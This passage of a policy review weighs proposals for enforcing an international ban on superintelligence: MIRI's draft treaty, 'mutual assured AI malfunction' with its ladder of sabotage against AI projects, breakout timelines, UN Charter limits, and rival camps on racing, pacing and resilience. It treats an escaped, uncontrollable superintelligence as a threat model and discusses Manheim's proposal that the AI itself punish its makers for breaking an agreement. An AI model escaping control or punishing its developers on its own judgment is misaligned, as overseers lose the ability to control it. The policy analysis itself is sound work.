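The draft also treats anyone who exceeds the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove what a developer intended. But today a training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would probably produce a model weaker than some that anyone can already download. The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, so most violations would be harmless in themselves.

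#### How it treats non-parties

The draft agreement would deny countries outside it powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. MIRI would also ban imports of AI services from those countries, partly so that companies there couldn't undercut firms that pay for safety and monitoring.

Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise assist prohibited research anywhere. A researcher who moved to a country outside the agreement to continue such work could face arrest. The draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers. MIRI proposes funding former AI developers' move into safer research, which would also make them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

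States that joined would get access to the members' computing for permitted uses, and poorer ones would also get technical help and have part of their costs paid. The United States and China would do much of the monitoring early on, when it costs the most. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how to treat states that still refuse. North Korea is a discouraging example because it built nuclear weapons anyway.

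#### Protective actions

Members would first try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or if there was no time for them, the draft treaty would allow "protective actions", including cyberattacks on a project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its hardware. A member could take these actions against any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, if there was "credible evidence" that the state or group was building superintelligence or was about to.

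The draft requires such attacks to be necessary and proportionate, and forbids members from using them to take territory or overthrow a government. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards.

However, the attacker decides for itself whether its evidence is credible. The council's review would not restrain the United States or China, since each could veto a finding against itself. China could also block a surprise inspection of a Chinese site, because the council must approve such inspections unanimously. The treaty therefore has no neutral enforcement between its two most important members, and each would depend on its own intelligence agencies and the threat of a protective action. The version from If Anyone Builds It avoids this by letting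 a majority of a larger council approve inspections. But the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it would have lost its veto over punishment, and the United States and China might object for the same reason.

#### Policing states that never consented

Under the draft, members would enforce limits on countries that never agreed to them. The government of such a country could reasonably ask what right two superpowers have to decide how large a model it may train. It might also suspect them of protecting their lead.

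Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, so stopping it is self-defence. MIRI adds that frightened governments might attack such projects with or without a treaty, and that the draft treaty gives them other options to try first. A reluctant state would also have a reason to join, because it would keep the access to chips that non-members lose.

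This is a good defence of the milder measures. No country is entitled to buy another's chips, and the United States and China would be giving up large training runs themselves, which weakens the charge of self-interest. It is a weaker defence of air strikes, because a state can justify force as self-defence only if the danger is real and near, and a government that refuses to sign may well disagree that it is. The people bombed would also have had no say in the rule.

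### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues focus on the hardest case, a superpower that tries to build superintelligence. They think a voluntary halt would fail because armies want the capabilities it would forbid. They propose relying on "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each superpower deters the others by threatening to sabotage their most dangerous AI projects.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". It argues that a rival who builds superintelligence will either lose control of it or be able to dominate everyone else, and that other powers can't accept either outcome, so they will disable the project before it succeeds. If each government expects this, none has much reason to try. The name imitates "mutual assured destruction", the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still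 destroy the attacker. But nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under this proposal states threaten to stop a project before it is finished.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a ladder:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn how the project works.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data or the weights. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the developers may not suspect an attack.
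3. Hackers openly attack the cooling or power supply of a data centre.
4. Missiles hit the data centre or its power station.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think a developer couldn't easily protect itself. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and wouldn't stop hackers or disloyal staff. They claim this kind of deterrence already exists by default, but think governments should make it more stable by explaining what they would attack and how, putting large data centres far from cities, and not fortifying them. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.

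The argument assumes that losing the race would be disastrous for the loser. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, points out that this depends on how far apart the rivals are. If Chinese systems stay nearly as good as American ones, China probably won't lose its power just because an American company finishes a week earlier. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China could steal the winning model.

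Defenders of the proposal answer that a small gap can suddenly become a large one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research without human help. If that made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal about five years of ordinary progress. A government that expected this would have a reason to act early, even against a rival only slightly ahead.

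#### Seeing the danger in time

A government that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project must know what to target and when. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible mistakes. American spies might see China buying large numbers of chips for a cloud-computing service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Or they might track the chips but miss a new method that uses them far more efficiently. DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials and developers in January 2025, which suggests that counting chips isn't enough.

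False alarms would be common even if the intelligence were good. Suppose that one in a hundred large AI projects is dangerous, and that spies recognise 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly suspect 5% of the harmless ones. About 85% of their alarms would be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit harmless data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts their policy. They are right, and the inspections they call for would reduce the problem. But poor information does more harm when a government has promised to act on it.

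#### Where is the red line?

Nuclear deterrence works partly because nobody can mistake a nuclear attack for something else. But AI improves gradually, and a rival can keep advancing in steps that are each too minor to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem".

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest intelligence recursion as a red line. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis objects that this is about the last possible moment to react, and that the recursion might proceed too quickly for anyone to stop it. Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat.

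Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also say a red line need not be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be. But a rival can easily avoid shutting down a power grid, whereas AI companies already use their own models for research, and each improvement takes them closer to recursion even without hostile intent. A vague rule would therefore leave companies and governments unsure whether everyday work crosses the line.

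#### Would a government carry out the threat?

An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American superiority to the risk of nuclear war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine a superpower starting a war over something that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

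Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to shift as governments come to understand the danger. They see a state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor, and sabotage against it as self-defence. But each side could describe its own project as defensive and the other's as a bid for dominance.

Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government studies the other's progress and is constantly tempted to strike. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up in AI research, and protect their societies against AI's dangers. He thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment decides who wins. If he is right, his plan is much safer than a standing threat of sabotage. But it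 does little about a superintelligence that escapes its builder's control, since both countries could continue the research that might produce one.

#### Sabotage buys time

An attack might also fail to stop the project. Developers can save copies of a partly trained model, repair the damage and continue elsewhere. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. If a similar attack disabled 11% of the chips at the start of a 29-day training run, the run would finish less than four days late.

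Spreading the work over many sites would make sabotage even harder. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without nuclear weapons. In the simulated crises that Abecassis has taken part in, the two countries often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the projects down. He admits that the sample is small.

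Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is worthwhile. They argue that a rival guarding against sabotage has to spend money and effort on security instead of research, and that it reveals its intentions if it refuses to negotiate. One defender of the idea, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that governments could agree to keep their computing in a few large sites so that it stayed vulnerable to attack. Mazarr instead advises the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. That would protect it from attack but make any treaty much harder to verify.

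Both sides in this debate want some of the same things. Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as a route to agreements with inspections. Abecassis wants earlier limits that outsiders can see, such as limits on large concentrations of chips, and the draft treaty he helped write includes them. Sabotage is more plausible as a last resort to back up such limits than as a substitute for them. It is also more plausible against a small country than against a superpower, because a small country usually can't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

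### What the UN Charter allows

The Charter of the United Nations bars its members from the "threat or use of force" against another state, with two exceptions. A state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council may authorise force to deal with a threat to peace.

The draft treaty relies on self-defence, but training an AI model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is about to happen. They often cite the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841, after a British raid on an American steamer, that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run that might produce a dangerous system months later would not meet that standard. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building a nuclear bomb, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned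 the attack.

Members of an AI treaty could try to consent to such attacks in advance, but the Charter prevails over any other treaty that conflicts with it. Their consent also could not remove the rights of a country that had never joined. The Charter forbids threats of force as well, so a government that openly threatened to bomb its rival's data centres might break the law even if it never attacked. A cyberattack that wrecked cooling equipment would probably count as force, but lawyers disagree about whether one that only spoiled a training run would.

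Authorisation from the Security Council would solve the legal problem, but it requires nine of the fifteen votes, and the United States and China could each veto an attack on their own projects or an ally's. The Council could authorise force against a smaller outsider only if none of the five permanent members vetoed it.

Powerful states sometimes use force without permission, as the United States and Israel did against Iran. The law still affects whether allies help afterwards and whether other governments accept the explanation. It also protects states from attacks based on false accusations. If any country could legally bomb a data centre by saying it feared superintelligence, some would do so for other reasons.

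### Breakout time

Every response takes time, and some training runs are short. As with Iran's uranium, the violator's breakout time sets the deadline. Enforcement can prevent a violation only if

detection time + decision time + action time < breakout time.

At the speed assumed earlier, a country with 100,000 H100s in a declared data centre could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. In one scenario, the country expels the inspectors on the first day. In the other, it disguises the run as ordinary work for customers, and the inspectors take two weeks to notice. The draft treaty gives an accused state five days to explain itself. The times for a decision and an attack are guesses.

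| Step | Inspectors expelled | Run disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 day | 14 days |
| Explanation from the accused | 5 days | 5 days |
| Decision | 7 days | 7 days |
| Preparation and attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| **Total** | **20 days** | **33 days** |

Other governments could finish an attack nine days before the run ended in the open case, but they would be four days too late in the disguised one. If they attacked without waiting for an explanation, they could stop the disguised run with one day to spare, but they would also be more likely to attack by mistake. Sanctions would hardly matter in either case, because they usually take months or years to have much effect.

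The result also depends on whether the attack destroys every saved copy of the model. Suppose it comes on day 20 and destroys 90% of the chips. If a copy survives, the remaining 10,000 chips can finish the run in another 90 days. If no copy survives, the run must start again and will take 290 days on those chips. The attackers would therefore have to find the copies as well as the chips, and the copies could be hard to find because a model's weights fit on a few hard drives.

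Governments can respond faster if they prepare. They could agree in advance that expelling inspectors will trigger an immediate shutdown of the chips, which would remove most of the delay. Israel bombed Iran one day after the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach, but Israel had planned the attack long before.

Governments can also lengthen breakout time. With a tenth as many chips, the run would take 290 days. The draft treaty requires a year's notice from any country that wants to leave, during which it must help ensure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. This protects other countries only if the departing country obeys the treaty during that year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting chips exist at all may leave too little time to react. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need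 a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. Scher and colleagues chose not to propose this because people would also lose the use of today's AI.

A hidden project's breakout time starts long before its training run, while its leaders are still collecting chips and staff. If other governments discover the project only when the run begins, most of the time they had to respond is gone. Finding a project early therefore gains them more time than preparing to attack faster.

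### Leaving the punishment to the AI

All these measures fail if a country builds a superintelligence and can then ignore everyone else. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a punishment that would still apply. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gain, and would leave the superintelligence itself to enforce this.

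A system trained on large amounts of human writing would learn about the agreement. If it shared ordinary human ideas of fairness, it might deny rewards to the people who had cheated to build it, or even punish them. Anyone thinking of cheating would have to take that into account. Manheim argues that this threat requires no new inspectors or courts, and much less consensus than a treaty, because it applies even to cheaters who never signed anything.

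The threat would most discourage developers who already expect their AI to care about fairness. A system that did not care about fairness might not care about its makers either, so Manheim thinks building one would be foolish. But a government racing for military dominance wants a system that obeys it and nobody else, and it may believe it can build one. It could also try to keep the agreement out of the training data, though Manheim thinks that might be nearly impossible if enough people had written about it. He claims only that the threat would shift incentives "at least marginally".

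## Do rule-breakers make an agreement pointless?

Inspections and penalties cannot guarantee that nobody will ever build a forbidden system. People who accept this still disagree about what to do. Some want the most careful developers to stay ahead, and others want the great powers to enforce a ban. A third group would prepare now and slow down only if the danger grows, while a fourth would focus less on rule-breakers and more on protecting whatever they might attack.

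### Stay ahead of the careless

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one of the most developed recent cases for keeping careful developers in the lead in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is too simple, since it needs little more than data and raw computation. If one company doesn't build it, he argues, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to make them stop.

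Amodei adds a plan to Vinge's argument. He would deny autocracies chips and chipmaking machines, which he thinks could slow them down by a few years. Democracies could then use that time to build more carefully, while their own laws restrained the race between their companies. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to itself in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It warned that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace".

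Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go much further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They expect China to sign a treaty and cheat, while American courts hold American companies to it. They cite the Soviet record on arms control and Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other powers knew about and did not punish. They conclude that the United States should withhold chips and other inputs from its adversaries and develop AI as quickly as possible.

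But a leading country can slow down for safety only until its rival catches up. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the American lead over China at about eight months. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months. The two figures are close because a pause longer than the lead lets the rival pass. So Amodei's buffer of a few years doesn't exist yet, and a country that goes as fast as possible uses none of its lead for safety. The belief that others will build anyway also leads more developers to build. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has given it as a reason for joining the race.

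Supporters reply that the lead could grow. According to the Institute for Progress, the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but their developers can use only ten times as much as China's, because China buys, smuggles and rents so many foreign chips. The institute thinks tighter controls and better protection against distillation might, in the best case, extend the lead to more than two years.

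Even a long lead protects people only if the careful developer's AI can stop or withstand a dangerous one that somebody else builds later. Otherwise the lead only delays the disaster. By June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a coalition of democracies to share chips and cyberdefences and to "contain and outcompete" regimes that stayed outside. That might work against a hostile army, but nobody knows whether it would work against an escaped superintelligence.

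Amodei is open to international rules. He hopes the whole world will eventually join his coalition, and he says stricter measures may be necessary fairly soon. Dodge and Hochberg reject a treaty outright, partly because they consider verification almost impossible. But their own plan depends on knowing where the chips go, and they complain that nobody polices this properly today. If the United States learned to track chips well enough to keep them from China, it would have much of the information that treaty inspectors need.

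### A ban that rulers want to keep

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. Its reply begins, "Not if they understand the threat." In its view, superintelligence built with anything like today's knowledge would kill everyone, including whoever built it, so a ruler who understood this would want the treaty enforced to save his own life.

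The writers argue that people who expect countries to defect are imagining a ruler who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that such a ruler might gamble. This fits the earlier game-theory example, in which building alone was worth the risk when the chance of disaster was below about 6%.

The writers rely on other leaders to deter a ruler who remains unconvinced. If the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believed that their lives depended on nobody building superintelligence, and said plainly that they would act in self-defence, few rulers would want to test them. The writers accept that this requires real monitoring and, as a last resort, war.

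They also observe that North Korea defied the world to get nuclear weapons but has never used them, because its leaders don't want to die. This comparison is less comforting than they intend, because North Korea could build nuclear weapons without taking the suicidal step of using them, whereas building superintelligence would itself be suicidal.

The hardest objection to answer is that the ban works only if the most powerful governments believe in the danger, and well-informed people disagree about it. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong, and an estimate of about 20% from Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist. Both are far below the near-certainty asserted in the book's companion.

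But Scher and colleagues argue that rulers need only believe the risk is 10%, not close to 100%, because governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. In the game-theory example, a 10% risk also made restraint the better choice for a country that trusted its rival to hold back.

The government that doubts the danger might be that of the United States or China. A coalition can frighten a small state but could not safely threaten either of these. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency, and adding restrictions as governments come to take the danger more seriously, but this plan fails if either the United States or China never does.

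### Prepare now, slow down if necessary

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop the tools to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI. A commentator quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not strapping a giant rocket engine to the car.

The next month, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defined the idea more precisely. Governments and companies would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one of these thresholds would have incentives to move chips and staff to making AI safer, strengthening society's defences, or spreading existing AI.

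Fist, Khan and colleagues, who wrote the report for the Institute for Progress, don't think the evidence justifies slowing down yet. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they add that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm, particularly if governments regulated badly. So they chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger proved small.

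Verification is the clearest example. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for checking what AI chips are doing. The Institute for Progress wants government and industry to form a consortium that would lend researchers AI hardware and build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. The consortium would also run contests in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. The institute warns that without verification tools, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing", because inspectors who can't tell permitted work from forbidden work would have to stop both.

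Scher and colleagues object that waiting could mean acting too late. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a company could pass the threshold before anyone noticed. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control who ran it as well as who trained new ones. The number of chips to account for would also keep rising. If Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold annual growth holds, inspectors who started two years later would face about six times as much new computing power every quarter.

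The institute's best defence is that no government is offering a ban now, as Scher and colleagues admit. Preparation therefore isn't displacing an agreement that somebody was about to sign. The two camps would disagree only if the US and Chinese governments were willing to agree to a ban now.

The time to prepare may be short. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that AI could fully automate their research by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, an independent testing group, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

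### Strengthen the defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think stopping the spread of AI is the wrong goal. They compared AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They recommended resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They also warned that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

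The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium and that rivals can match frontier models within months. It concludes that controls on the spread of AI gain a few months at most, and that governments would have to keep extending them to open models, online access and perhaps the movements of researchers. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the controls would fail all at once, and a society that had relied on them would be unprepared.

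Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software security. Automated tools have been better than unaided humans at finding software flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. For biology, they point out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can intervene at those points, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, whether or not the attacker used AI.

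They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but not about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he took up their question of whether AI is normal. By their account, he thinks it is not, because AI develops new abilities that even its developers did not foresee, so the history of earlier inventions is a poor guide.

Scher and colleagues object more specifically that some attacks may be much cheaper than the defences against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers could be ahead for a time. The Institute for Progress, which also favours resilience, agrees about biology, because AI can quickly give attackers the knowledge they mostly lack, while defenders mostly need factories and equipment that take years to build.

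Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition won't be smooth, that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the American government has invested too little in resilience. They still think building resilience would achieve more than restrictions that constrain honest companies and weaken over time anyway. Their argument is persuasive for cyberattacks and terrorism. But resilience would do little against a superintelligence that nobody can control, and their case depends on that danger being remote or manageable. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay critical of them, disputes this assumption, calling it "deeply wrong" to think people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

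### What delay is worth

Three of these camps want to gain time but disagree about how. The value of that time depends on what people do with it and who might overtake them.

Suppose a careful developer building superintelligence today would run a 20% risk of disaster, and each year of safety work would remove 15% of the remaining risk. Suppose also that a careless rival would run a 40% risk, and that the careful developer is sure to finish first if it doesn't delay. The last column shows how likely the rival would have to be to finish first before the delay did more harm than good.

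| Delay | Risk if the careful developer still wins | Delay backfires if the rival's chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18.4% | 7% |
| 2 years | 14.5% | 22% |
| 10 years | 3.9% | 45% |

Scher and colleagues think the United States could gain roughly six months by pausing alone. In this example, that removes less than a tenth of the risk, and even a modest chance of being overtaken would cancel the benefit. A joint pause with China, which they think might last a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere, is better because it lasts longer and the most capable rival has stopped too. But if nobody used the time for safety work, the risk would stay at 20%, and any chance of losing to the rival would make the delay harmful.

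The ten-year row resembles Plan A, the American-Chinese deal proposed by the AI Futures Project. In the project's scenario, *AI 2040*, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay "gives society more time to prepare". But according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with the deal, and he and his co-authors give something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening.

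A short pause could be worth more than the table implies if it came when AI systems could do safety research. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an "irresponsible gamble", because early systems may be unable to solve the safety problem and those that can may already be too dangerous to use. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that could last for decades.

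Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei expects powerful AI to compress a century of scientific and economic progress into a decade, and some people who are ill now would die waiting for it. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. If the risk of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people is r, removing 15% of that risk saves 1.2 billion × r lives on average. The lives lost and saved are equal when r is 0.5%, or 5% if superintelligence would prevent every death.

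This counts only deaths, and only people alive today, but it shows why the argument over lost benefits is mostly about how likely disaster is. Someone who puts the chance at 20% should accept the year's delay even on the most optimistic view of what AI could do for medicine, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should refuse.

People would give up less under an agreement if they kept the AI they already have, as the draft treaty allows. In the Plan A interview, Kokotajlo thought that even AI frozen at today's abilities would change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did. Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including losses for industry and investors, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, the end of the American lead, and new powers that a government could abuse.

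### An agreement with some violators

An agreement that a few actors break can still delay a disaster by leaving fewer and smaller projects. Suppose twenty developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The first disaster would come after five or six years on average. If an agreement left only four of them, and a shortage of chips halved each one's annual risk, the average wait would be about fifty years.

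The four that remain may well be the most reckless. If each was five times as dangerous as the others to begin with, the average wait would be about three years without an agreement and about ten with one. Reckless violators make the agreement less effective, but not worse than nothing, since they would have been building anyway.

One important exception is that if a careful developer could finish first and protect everyone from the others, an agreement that stopped it would remove that protection. Amodei's case for staying ahead depends on such protection being possible, but a leader with an eight-month advantage might not have time to turn a safe superintelligence into a worldwide defence.

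Smaller projects also affect whether cheating is worthwhile. In the Plan A scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and advance fast enough to win, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. A reader replied on the group's blog that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America down. Dodge and Hochberg similarly argue that slowing everyone else benefits the country that is behind.

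That objection leaves out what China would give up. Its declared data centres would be under the same limits, and if inspectors found the secret project, the deal would probably collapse and leave China behind in a renewed race. But the objection is sound for a country that expects to lose the race whatever it does. Such a country might gladly slow its own project if the deal also slowed America's.

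### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement comes from different views of how much harm a single violation could do. A violation today would probably do very little, so the disagreement is about systems that don't exist yet. If one of those systems could escape and disempower everyone, delaying it helps only if someone solves the safety problem in the meantime. If the worst a violator could do is help criminals and terrorists, the agreement can tolerate a few violators.

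The size of the lead is easier to measure, but estimates range from about three to thirteen months, depending on whether people compare test scores, chips or released models. A longer lead strengthens both the case for staying ahead and the case for one country pausing alone. Theft could reduce the lead to almost nothing. The Institute for Progress believes that well-resourced states can already steal the weights of leading models and that companies can't yet prevent it.

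Whether defence can keep up probably depends on the field. The institute estimates that AI's abilities in cyberattacks double about every five months, and that Chinese and open models trail the frontier by about eight months. At those rates, defenders who used the newest models would have tools roughly three times as capable as the attackers' by the institute's measure, but many hospitals and small utilities don't use the newest models.

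The evidence is thinner for biology. The institute reports that, as of mid-2025, AI had given no significant measured help to novices trying to make biological weapons, but models have since improved on every biology test. The institute also proposes an early-warning system for new pathogens. It would cost $80 million a year, far less than a pandemic would, and it would be useful even if no one broke an AI agreement.
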